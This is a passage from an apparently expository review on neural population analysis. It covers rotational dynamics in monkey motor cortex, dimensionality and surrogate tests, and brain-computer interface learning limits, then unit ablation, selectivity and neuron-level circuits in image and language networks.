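In two dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix turns the state (a, b) into the velocity (−ωb, ωa), where ω is a constant. The dot product of the state and the velocity is −ωab + ωab = 0, so the velocity is always perpendicular to the state. The state therefore moves in a circle around the origin at ω radians per second.

Since such a matrix can describe only rotation, the fit returns a plane of rotation for any data, even if the rotation is very weak. The evidence for rotation must therefore come from how well the matrix fits. In the monkeys, it predicted the velocities nearly as well as the best unrestricted matrix. The plane contained 28 percent of the total variance on average, close to the 29 percent in the second and third principal components together. Usually two or three such planes together contained 50 to 70 percent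 of the variance.

The state also rotated in the same direction for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions. Faster reaches did not make it rotate faster. In monkey A, the fitted speed was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones, but the size of the rotation grew with the speed of the reach.

Churchland and colleagues then ran the same analysis on two sets of simulated neurons, one tuned to the hand's velocity and the other to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, and on recordings from the monkeys' muscles. None showed consistent rotations. Yet a model with two rotations, one fast and one slow, reproduced a shoulder muscle's activity with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Only the size and starting phase of the rotations differed between reaches. The researchers concluded from this that rotations are a plausible way to generate a movement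 that isn't rhythmic. They left open whether the motor cortex produces the rotations alone or in loops with other areas and the spinal cord.

### How a sequence becomes a rotation

The objection is that neurons can produce such a plot without driving one another. In this invented example, the second neuron has the same response as the first, one step later:

| Moment | Neuron 1 (spikes) | Neuron 2 (spikes) |
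|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

With neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis, the points trace an anticlockwise loop. If every reach makes the two neurons fire in this order, the loop always runs in the same direction. A stronger response makes it larger but no faster, as in the monkeys. Neuron 1 need not influence neuron 2 for this to happen, because both could be following a signal from elsewhere with different delays.

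Lebedev and colleagues (2019) made this case in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, using simulations and Churchland's own recordings. They found that rotations appear when neurons reach peak firing one after another, in a similar order across conditions. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* develops the same idea, with activity that passes through the population as a wave.

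The simulated neurons in the 2012 controls had no such spread of delays. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching*, simulated velocity-tuned neurons that led or lagged the movement by different amounts, and rotations appeared. The most direct argument against the older view had been that cells tuned to movement cannot produce rotations, and this result removes it.

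Principal component analysis can also produce oscillations that are not in the data. Maxwell Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that this can happen when the data are smooth, or when they contain one pattern shifted in time or space. In smooth data, neighbouring moments resemble each other, so slow patterns account for most of the variance. The first component may rise once over the recording while the second rises and falls, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. Ordinary cross-validation doesn't reveal the artefact, because the held-out data are just as smooth.

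Short analysis windows make the problem worse. The fastest rotations that Churchland and colleagues describe run at about 2.5 cycles per second, so the 200 milliseconds in their main plots cover half a turn at most. Half a turn is easier to produce by accident than several full turns. But the method does not find strong rotations in every recording from the motor cortex. They are weak or absent when a monkey shapes its hand to grasp an object.

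### Comparing the data with surrogates

Nearly all neural data are smooth and correlated, so a useful test has to show whether a finding goes beyond these properties. Elsayed and Cunningham designed such a test in *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017). They arranged a recording as an array indexed by neuron, time and condition. They then generated artificial arrays, called surrogates, that match the real one in their averages and in their covariances across neurons, times and conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible. The surrogates are as smooth as the data and about as low-dimensional.

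Researchers run the same analysis on the recording and on many surrogates. Suppose rotation explains 60 percent of the variance in the real velocities. If it explains 50 to 70 percent in a typical surrogate, the rotations are an expected by-product of simpler features. If only 2 of 1,000 surrogates reach 60 percent, those simpler features would rarely produce rotations this strong. The dynamical structure in the motor cortex passed this test, so smoothness and ordinary correlations can't fully account for it.

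A consistent firing order could still explain the result. The surrogates preserve how neurons covary and how time points covary, but not which neuron peaks at which time, so a real sequence would stand out from them just as a real dynamical system would.

Michaels and colleagues tested that alternative more directly. For each neuron, they changed which response went with which reach, while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the motor cortex and in a dynamical model depended on the original match between responses and reaches, but those in simulated neurons with lagged velocity tuning did not. This favours the dynamical view, although the test rules out only the kind of lagged tuning they simulated.

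*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* provides separate evidence without looking for rotations. It tests whether a recording is simpler when broken down by neuron or by condition. A few response patterns should be enough to describe every neuron if neurons respond to outside variables, or every condition if the population follows its own dynamics. All the visual cortex recordings were simpler by neuron, and all the motor cortex recordings were simpler by condition. Of the existing models of motor cortex, only the dynamical ones matched the motor cortex recordings.

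Even a genuine dynamical system need not be located in the motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in both motor and somatosensory cortex when monkeys had to return an arm to a posture after a device pushed it. Rotations also appeared in artificial networks trained to control a model arm using feedback from it, even when the networks had no connections between their units, apparently because the arm and its feedback signals formed part of the loop. Finding rotations therefore doesn't establish the strong hypothesis, in which inputs are negligible. Feedback from the limb can't explain the first 150 milliseconds or so of the rotations in Churchland's reaching data, because the hand had not yet moved, but signals from other brain areas could.

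The number of neurons also affects these tests. In the posture study, rotations that were significant against surrogates lost significance when the analysis used fewer neurons. A failed test on a small recording is therefore weak evidence that a population lacks dynamics.

### A simple task has few dimensions

Activity can also be low-dimensional because the animal is doing very little. Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and their co-workers turned this suspicion into a bound in a 2017 preprint, *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*. If activity varies smoothly with the conditions of a task, there are only so many different patterns the task can produce, however many neurons there are. Roughly, the limit is

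D ≤ (L₁/ℓ₁) × (L₂/ℓ₂) × …

Each L is the range of one task variable, and each ℓ is how far that variable has to move before the population's activity changes substantially. (The full formula includes a constant that depends on how ℓ is defined.) Gao and colleagues call the right-hand side the neural task complexity.

Suppose a monkey's reach lasts 600 milliseconds and the population's activity changes substantially every 150 milliseconds. Suppose also that reaches can go in any direction around a circle, and that activity changes substantially every 90 degrees. Time and direction each contribute a factor of 4, so the activity can have at most 16 dimensions. If a researcher records a thousand neurons and finds twelve dimensions, the circuit is using three-quarters of the dimensions that the task and the smoothness of its responses allow. A researcher who compared the twelve dimensions with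 the number of neurons might wrongly conclude that the circuit compresses its activity to about 1 percent of what is possible.

Researchers should therefore compare the measured dimensionality with both the limit and the number of neurons. If it is far below both, something in the circuit probably restricts the activity. If it is close to the limit, adding neurons won't reveal more dimensions, but a richer task might. In recordings from monkeys that reached in a few directions, Gao and colleagues found dimensionality not far below the limit, so the low dimensionality of such recordings is poor evidence for the strong principle.

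According to the theory, the number of neurons experimenters need to record to recover the shape of a population's trajectories grows only with the logarithm of the task complexity. If the task is simple, a hundred randomly sampled neurons may give a fair picture of millions.

### The small components

If activity looks low-dimensional because tasks are simple, complex stimuli should reveal more dimensions. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse visual cortex while the mice saw 2,800 natural images. With so many neurons, noise alone would produce thousands of components with some variance. So the team showed every image twice, found the components from the first showing, and measured how closely the two responses agreed along each one. Noise differs between showings,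 so it averages out and leaves the variance that the images caused.

The variance fell off as a power law, approximately 1/n for the nth component. The hundredth component had about a hundredth of the variance of the first but was still reliable, and the pattern continued without a clear end, so no small set of directions contained all of the signal.

The same spectrum can look low- or high-dimensional. If the variances of 2,800 components fall off exactly as 1/n, the first 40 hold half the total variance and the participation ratio is about 44. A researcher could therefore report either 44 dimensions or thousands.

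Stringer and colleagues proposed that the decline takes this form because the visual cortex has about as many dimensions as it can while still responding similarly to similar images. If variance fell off much more slowly, the small components would dominate, and tiny changes in an image could cause large changes in the response. A faster decline would leave the code with fewer dimensions than it could have. Simpler sets of images did produce a faster decline, as the theory predicts and Gao's argument suggests.

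*The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* also describes power laws of this kind, in recordings that cover much more of the brain. It notes that if the variance declines more slowly than 1/n, Fisher information can become unbounded. Adding neurons would then keep adding information, without the upper bound that information-limiting noise imposes.

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) extended the search to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. They used light-beads microscopy, which, according to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, lets researchers record a hundred times as many neurons together. To exclude noise, they counted a dimension only if activity in one group of neurons reliably predicted activity in another.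 The number of dimensions grew with the number of neurons recorded, with no sign of levelling off.

Half of the variance nevertheless lay in sixteen dimensions, all related to the animals' behaviour. This partly explains how the finding can coexist with a participation ratio that levels off. Suppose half the variance is spread evenly over sixteen directions and the other half evenly over K more. Increasing K from 100 to 10,000 raises the participation ratio only from 55 to 64. The ratio is insensitive to a long tail of small components, whereas a count of reliable dimensions includes every one that is detectable.

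Manley and colleagues found that the smaller dimensions had no immediate relation to behaviour and involved fine-grained patterns across the whole cortex. They suggest that these dimensions reflect internal and perhaps cognitive variables. They may be right, but a dimension can be reliable without mattering to the animal. Two groups of cells will predict each other if they share any input, even one that reflects only slow changes in arousal or metabolism. The result is strong evidence that cortical activity has more than a few dimensions, but it doesn't rule out that a few dimensions carry most of the activity that a particular task depends on.

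### Asking monkeys for unusual activity

Recordings of natural behaviour cannot show whether a circuit is unable to produce other patterns of activity or the behaviour simply did not require them. To find out, an experimenter has to set the animal a task that does require them. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did so with a brain–computer interface that converted recorded neural activity directly into cursor movements. They chose the conversion rule, so they could decide which patterns of activity would succeed.

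Two monkeys used a brain-computer interface to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. The interface used 85 to 91 units recorded in the motor cortex. Each day began with an ordinary rule for converting the units' activity into cursor movement, which the monkey could use well. The researchers also estimated the ten-dimensional subspace that captured how the units naturally varied together, which they called the intrinsic manifold. The interface first converted the units' activity into these ten dimensions, then converted the result into the cursor's velocity.

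They then changed the rule in one of two ways. Changing the second step kept the relevant activity inside the subspace, so the monkey could succeed by using familiar patterns for new purposes. Changing the first step moved the relevant direction partly out of the subspace, so the monkey had to produce new combinations of activity.

For example, suppose natural activity lies on the flat sheet from the first section, where neuron 3's count is always the average of the other two, and the cursor's speed is at first neuron 1 minus neuron 2. A change inside the sheet might make the speed neuron 1 minus neuron 3, and the monkey could learn to fire neuron 1 harder. A change outside the sheet might make it neuron 3 minus the average of neurons 1 and 2. Every natural pattern would then give a speed of zero, so the monkey could move the cursor only by breaking the relationship between the neurons. The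 changes in the experiment were milder, since the monkeys could still move the cursor to some extent under either kind.

The monkeys learned the new rule much better in the 42 sessions where it stayed inside the subspace than in the 54 where it did not. When the original rule returned, they were briefly worse at it if the new rule had stayed inside the subspace, a sign that they had adapted, but not if it had gone outside. They did not get better at learning outside the subspace as the study went on.

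Sadtler and colleagues checked whether the rules outside the subspace were harder in some other way. The two kinds of change impaired performance equally at first, moved the relevant directions by similar angles and required similar changes in the tuning of single neurons. In one monkey, the number of possible strategies was also matched. The monkeys barely moved their hands in either case. The choice of ten dimensions was somewhat arbitrary, since the best estimate varied from 4 to 16 between days, but it averaged about ten.

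A task-complexity limit explains why a monkey doesn't produce certain patterns when nothing calls for them, but not why it fails to produce them when they would earn a reward. The correlations between neurons before the change predicted what the monkey could learn afterwards, so the subspace reflects a real restriction and not only the analyst's method of description.

The experiment tested which states a population can reach, but not whether it can pass through them in any order. Oby and colleagues (2025) tested the order in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*. They observed the natural time courses of activity in monkeys' motor cortex, then used a brain–computer interface to challenge the animals to depart from them, including by going through a sequence backwards. The monkeys couldn't do it, even though, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the team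 work, they received visual feedback showing them how and a reward for success.

We would expect this if the population behaved as a dynamical system. If the state at x naturally moves with velocity Mx, retracing its path requires a velocity of −Mx. An outside input would have to supply −2Mx, half to cancel the natural motion and half to reverse it. If the population were only following signals that the monkey could vary freely, the monkey should not find it especially difficult to run them backwards.

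The animal couldn't change the order of activity on demand, which makes that order very hard to dismiss as a product of smoothing or of principal component analysis. But in the dispute over rotations, Lebedev's consistent sequence of firing could be just as hard to reverse, so the finding does not show that the activity rotates or that jPCA describes it correctly.

These limits apply to what monkeys can do on demand, and may not hold over longer periods. Orsborn's commentary on the study in *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025), describes the time courses only as unable to change rapidly. Sadtler's team had already suggested that monkeys might learn rules outside the subspace if they practised for days. Members of the same group confirmed this in *New neural activity patterns emerge with long-term learning* (2019), in which monkeys gradually produced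 combinations of activity that they had not shown before. The subspace therefore limits what a circuit can do within a few hours, but longer practice can change that limit.

These experiments also can't show where the restriction comes from. The monkey had to produce the required activity itself, so it could have failed because of the connections within the motor cortex, because of the inputs it could send there, or because it couldn't work out which neurons to change. Researchers could instead stimulate the neurons directly. If the cortex's own connections keep activity within the subspace, activity pushed out of it should quickly return. This test would also need careful controls, because forcing activity along a chosen direction can change behaviour through a mechanism the system does not normally use, as researchers have found in language models.

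## Whether individual units matter in artificial networks

Researchers can routinely do things to an artificial network that are difficult or impossible in an animal, including training the whole network again under different rules. These interventions did not quickly settle whether individual units matter. In 2018, researchers who removed units from image classifiers drew opposite conclusions, largely because they measured the damage differently.

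### Removing one unit at a time

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) began by asking why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They expected memorising networks to use more of their capacity and therefore to lose more accuracy when units were removed. To force networks to memorise, they shuffled some of the training labels. As the researchers removed more units, these networks lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

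The team then tested whether the selective units were the important ones. They measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all other classes. If the two averages are 0.9 and 0.1, the index is 0.8/1.0, or 0.8. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average for every class scores 0. In convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, the set of activations that one filter produces across the image.

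Morcos and colleagues removed each unit by fixing its activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, selective units again mattered no more than others. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying such units may mislead researchers who are trying to understand networks. They saw a parallel with the work of Rigotti, Raposo and Zylberberg on neurons with mixed or no selectivity.

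### Damage that the average hides

Bolei Zhou and David Bau had helped to develop Network Dissection, which gives units labels such as "dog", so this result directly challenged their work. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals but measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Removing that unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

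These numbers are compatible because an average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to 73 points, and a handful of classes can account for most of it. Similarly, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls halved the network's ability to recognise them but had almost no effect on the overall score. In the last convolutional layer, more than half the units each caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

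With 365 classes, removing any part of the network will probably seem to damage at least one class badly. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one of the rotated directions, and rotated the rest back. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy this way than when they removed a real unit, which is good evidence that the units' own axes are special in these networks. The more selective a unit was, the more its removal damaged the worst-hit class. Removing enough of the right units could also make the network lose a class almost entirely. Removing the five most damaging units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of units at random had a negligible effect.

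Selective units matter, but each mainly for a few classes. How much they matter also depends on training. In networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them, information about each class was spread over many more units, and removing a single unit did far less damage to any class. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that within one network some units mattered for most classes, others only for particular classes, and some for none.

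### Different layers and spare copies

Comparing units from different layers can produce a misleading correlation. Consider four invented units:

| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.1 | 4 points |
| B | First | 0.2 | 5 points |
| C | Second | 0.7 | 1 point |
| D | Second | 0.8 | 2 points |

Selective units can matter more within each layer but seem to matter less across the whole network if the layers with more selective units are also easier to do without. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Amjad, Liu and Geiger found it in networks that classified digits, clothing and small photographs (*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, 2018). They ranked units by how much each one's activation revealed about the class, then removed them in order. When they ranked the whole network together, informative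 units seemed unimportant or even harmful, but when they ranked each layer separately, removing the informative units usually did the most damage.

This explains only part of the earlier result. When Morcos and colleagues examined the layers of their CIFAR-10 network separately, they found that the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, with no relationship in the later ones. Their convolutional networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained this way, so differences between the networks may partly explain why the two results differ.

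Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively because a network often has spare copies of the same information. In one layer of their CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units to destroy the network's ability to classify. But 100 of those units were enough for full performance, so removing any one of the 250 would have revealed very little.

They also point out that two units can be sufficient together even if each is useless alone, like the two cells that jointly encoded a task variable in the discussion of mixed selectivity. Any method that scores units one by one will miss such pairs.

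### What happened without the sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron seemed an obvious exception because this single unit could classify film reviews almost as well as the whole network, but its discoverers had not tested how well reviews could be classified without it. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit and retrained the classifier on the rest. Accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences was 91.8 percent with all the units, 91.9 percent without the sentiment neuron and 88.5 percent with it alone. On longer reviews, the three figures were 92.3, 91.8 and 91.5 percent.

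They also trained a thousand classifiers, each on its own random sample of 100 units, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron. So the original claim that one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment was wrong, or at least badly overstated.

But Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs and did not silence it inside the language model while the model was writing. Their result shows that the information was also available elsewhere, but the model may still have used this unit. In the terms used for neurons, they tested content but not function. In later work on larger models, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that a single direction, which is a weighted combination of units, mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks. They also report that intervening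 on this direction changes what the models do.

### Why ablation cannot show what a network needs to learn

All these experiments removed part of a network after training. Suppose three units each have an activation of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and the next layer classifies an image as a cat if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing any one unit leaves a sum of 2 for cats, so the network still recognises every cat. A researcher who tests the units one at a time will conclude that none of them matters, even though removing all three would make the network miss every cat.

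Ablation can also make a useless unit look essential. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for every picture, and the next layer has learned to subtract 5 from its input. Fixing the unit at zero ruins the next layer's calculations, although the unit never carried any information. If the network had learned without this unit, it would have adjusted a constant instead. Holding the unit at its average avoids this error, but in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues it did more damage overall than fixing units at zero, which is why they chose zero.

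Neither method shows whether a network has to develop selective units to perform well. Testing this requires a network that never had them for comparison, and damaging a trained network does not produce one. The equivalent in an animal would be to change how its brain develops.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ari Morcos returned to the problem with Matthew Leavitt, who had earlier found that poorly selective neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex could improve decoding. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the quantity that training minimises:

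loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The second term uses the same index as before (with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero), averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α makes selectivity add to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, while a positive α makes training increase it. The average excludes the output layer, since its units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

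Each network was trained 20 times at each setting, from different random starting points. ResNet18, an 18-layer network, was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. ResNet20 and a network based on VGG16 were trained on CIFAR-10. The fourth column of the table converts the average index into a ratio, (1 + index)/(1 − index), which is how strongly a unit with that index responds to its preferred class compared with the others.

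| Network | Training | Average selectivity | Favourite class compared with the rest | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 0.35 | 2.08 times | 51.6% |
| ResNet18 | Moderate penalty | 0.22 | 1.56 times | 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | Strong penalty | 0.12 | 1.27 times | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | Ordinary | 0.22 | 1.56 times | Baseline |
| ResNet20 | Selectivity cut 2.5-fold | 0.09 | 1.19 times | No significant change |
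| ResNet20 | Selectivity cut 20-fold | 0.01 | 1.02 times | About 2% lower |
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 0.35 | 2.08 times | Baseline |
| VGG16 | Selectivity cut 5-fold | 0.07 | 1.15 times | 0.5% lower |

The typical unit was not very selective to begin with. In an ordinary ResNet20, a unit of average selectivity responded only about one and a half times as strongly to its top class as to the others. Accuracy changed little until almost all of this selectivity was removed, and in ResNet18 a moderate reduction in selectivity improved accuracy by two percentage points.

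Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest increase tested. In ResNet18, accuracy eventually fell to about 25 percent. Some units in ResNet20 had stopped responding to any input, a common fault of units that replace negative numbers with zero. Leavitt and Morcos switched to a function that lets small negative values through. The units responded again but accuracy did not recover, so unresponsive units can't explain the loss.

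A network can recognise cats even when each of its units responds almost equally, on average, to cats and everything else. The index averages a unit's responses over every picture in a class and every position in the picture, so it misses differences in where the unit responds. For example, a unit might detect vertical edges, which appear on the left in one class of pictures and on the right in another. The unit's average response is the same for both classes, so its index is 0, but the next layer can use the location of the response to separate them.

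### Checking whether the selectivity had moved

A network could also keep the penalty low while combinations of its units remain selective. Suppose one unit's average activation is 1.1 for cats and 1.0 for dogs, and another's is 1.0 for cats and 1.1 for dogs. Each unit has an index of only 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. But subtracting the second unit's average from the first's gives 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, so the pair can still separate the two animals along a slanting direction, as the two neurons in the first section did.

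Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. First, they compared networks using a statistic that is unaffected by rotations and other reversible linear changes. If the penalty had only rotated the selectivity into new directions, penalised networks would be as similar to ordinary networks as to each other. They were less similar to ordinary networks at every setting in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest penalty in ResNet18. This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the activity, but it doesn't show what the activity had lost.

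The second, more direct test was a search of each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity. This maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units. But the maximum was always higher than the selectivity of the individual units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed as the penalty grew.

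That exception is expected, because an output unit for "cat" takes a weighted sum of the layer before it, so some direction in that layer has to distinguish cats from everything else if the network is to work. Selectivity for classes therefore remained near the output, spread over many units. The experiment shows that a network needs class selectivity but doesn't need it in single units.

The penalty's effect also depended on layer depth. Penalizing only the first three layers raised accuracy in ResNet18 and did little harm in ResNet20. The penalty helped ResNet18 by less than half a point and made ResNet20 worse when it was applied only to the last three layers.

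### What the result does to cat neurons

In a summary for a wider audience, Meta AI (2020), where both researchers worked, compared selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. Meta AI argued that if networks can recognise cats without neurons selective for cats, researchers shouldn't try to understand networks by studying those neurons.

A network that has cat neurons may still use them, even if other networks can do the same task without any. Pagan's rats performed the same task with different mechanisms, so no single mechanism was necessary, but each rat still used one. Removing a network's bed unit reveals more about how that network recognises bedrooms than training another network that has no such unit. Retraining is useful for the more general question of whether a task requires selective units, and these image tasks mostly do not.

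Meta AI's study does not explain why ordinary training produces selectivity if networks can perform well without it. The penalised networks performed better than ordinary ones on images with blur or random noise, but were more easily misled by images altered for that purpose. Two networks with the same accuracy on ordinary test images can therefore rely on different things.

### A class is not a feature

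The index measures selectivity for the classes a network is trained to recognize, but most of the units that interest researchers respond to other features. If three in ten pictures of every class contain a curve at a particular angle, a unit that detects that curve perfectly has the same average activation for every class and an index of 0. The curve units that Olah and colleagues described could therefore look unselective by this measure, even though their function is among the best documented of any units.

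A unit with a low index can still provide substantial information about the class. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.5 for every picture in five of ten classes and 0 for the other five. Its highest class average is 0.5, and the average over the other nine classes is 4 × 0.5/9, or 0.22. The index is therefore 0.28/0.72, or 0.38. But the unit's activation shows which half of the classes a picture belongs to, which is one bit of information if the classes are equally common. A unit that responds to only one class has a perfect index of 1 but provides only 0.47 bits, because nine times out of ten it merely rules out that class. Four units that each split the classes in half, but in different ways, can identify all ten.

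This may help to explain why extra selectivity hurt. A layer has a limited number of units, and pushing each one towards a single class leaves fewer for properties that several classes share, such as wheels or fur. Morcos and colleagues had anticipated the general problem and repeated their tests with mutual information, which also counts information about several classes. They found much the same lack of a relationship. They also said that they had not measured selectivity for features, so their conclusions might not extend to it.

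There is some evidence that results about class selectivity do not extend to every kind of tuning. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita in which removing units that were highly selective for edge orientation harmed classification more than removing less selective ones. They also cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues in which removing units selective for linguistic features harmed language networks more than removing other units. Both are ablation studies, so they have the weaknesses described above.

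### A hypothesis that could fail

One problem is that the claim "individual units matter" is too vague to test. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to make it testable, starting from the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute that claim, because "foundation" is undefined. Predicting that a network will contain feature-selective neurons is better, but finding some would not show that the network uses them. Predicting that accuracy will fall when a researcher removes them is better still, because this is at least a claim about cause and effect.

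Removing parts of a network can test whether it relies more on single neurons or on combinations of them. If it relies on single neurons, removing one that is selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. If it relies more on combinations, removing a direction that represents curves across several neurons should do more damage than removing any single neuron. Both predictions can hold at once because a network may use single neurons and combinations together, so the damage from removing single neurons serves as the baseline.

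Zhou and colleagues had come close to this test when they compared units with rotated directions, but they chose those directions at random. A random direction is a weak baseline because it probably represents nothing in particular. The fair comparison is between the best unit for a feature and the best direction for it. This test still has the usual limits of ablation, since both predictions might fail in a network with spare copies of a curve detector.

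Leavitt and Morcos are also wary of the common practice of generating the image that activates a unit most and treating it as a description of the unit. A unit that responds to random static may have a plain grey square as its "best" image, which looks nothing like the images that activate it in practice. They advise researchers to be more skeptical of an explanation the more satisfying it feels. This is sensible advice, though it applies equally to elegant pictures of trajectories in state space.

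### Small circuits of neurons in language models

By the mid-2020s most interpretability research had moved to language models. Researchers usually assumed that the models' individual neurons were too muddled to be useful, so they turned to sparse autoencoders and similar methods to find better units to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce and Stanford University argue that the field gave up on neurons too early.

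A language model of the usual design, a transformer, alternates between two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between words, and blocks called MLPs process it at each word. An MLP works in two steps. It first calculates a long list of activations, h, applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. It then multiplies this list by a matrix to produce a shorter output:

m = W h

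Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had treated the entries of m as the neurons, but Arora and colleagues used the entries of h. Each entry of m is a mixture of all the neurons, and no function acts on those entries one at a time, so there is no particular reason to expect the axes of m to be meaningful. There is a reason to expect it of the axes of h, because a function does act on its entries one at a time, as in a layer of ReLU units, where rotating the axes changes what the layer computes.

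They tested the idea on grammar. Given "The parents", the model Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and given "The parent", the reverse. Some sentences put another noun in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Measure how much more strongly the model favours the correct verb than the incorrect one.
2. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to that preference, using 300 pairs of sentences.
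3. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions and call them the circuit.
4. Hold every other neuron at its average and see how much of the preference survives on 40 new pairs.
5. Do the opposite, holding the circuit at its average and leaving the other neurons alone.

Steps 4 and 5 each give a score. Suppose the model's preference is 4.0 normally and 0.5 with every neuron held at its average, a difference of 3.5 points. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, it recovers 3.3 of those points, for a "faithfulness" of 0.94. If the model without the circuit gives 0.7, only 0.2 of the points remain, for a "completeness" of 0.06. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, meaning it is sufficient for the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, meaning nothing outside it can take over. The completeness score addresses the problem of spare copies, which made removing single units an unreliable test.

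Circuits made from h were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made from m. That left them still somewhat larger than those built from sparse autoencoders. The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated each neuron's contribution in step 2. The standard method averages over several points between two inputs, which is slow and noisy in deep networks. Theirs replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations that are exact for the input in question, then calculates the contributions in a single pass. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, out of the hundreds of thousands in the model. (They count the same neuron at two different words as two.)

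They also studied a two-step task. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Small sets of neurons represented particular steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

This work removes one argument for sparse autoencoders, namely that only they can produce small circuits. Neurons also have the practical advantage of being part of the model, while an autoencoder only approximates the model's activity and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. An autoencoder may also split one feature among several dictionary entries. But the comparison depends on which autoencoders researchers use, and better ones might again produce smaller circuits than neurons do.

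The result shows that a behaviour can depend on a tiny, identifiable fraction of a network's neurons. The older finding that most units are dispensable had made this seem unlikely. But the result does not bring back Barlow's cardinal cells, because the two hundred neurons used to choose between "is" and "are" are still a small population, and each may do more than one thing. The same neuron could belong to circuits for grammar, geography and arithmetic, and a test of grammar would not reveal this.

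### Building networks with fewer connections

Researchers can also change the network instead of the method of analysis. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, language models in which most connection weights are zero. Arora and colleagues mention this approach among the responses to the belief that ordinary neurons aren't good units of analysis.

A network with few connections differs from a sparse autoencoder, which aims for few active units. In an ordinary network, a unit may take input from thousands of others, and listing them explains very little. If a unit has only five inputs and each is either on or off, there are 32 cases, and a person can check them all. Researchers hope that a unit with so few connections has a function they can describe, and that they can follow a calculation from unit to unit, much as Olah and colleagues followed line detectors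 into curve detectors.

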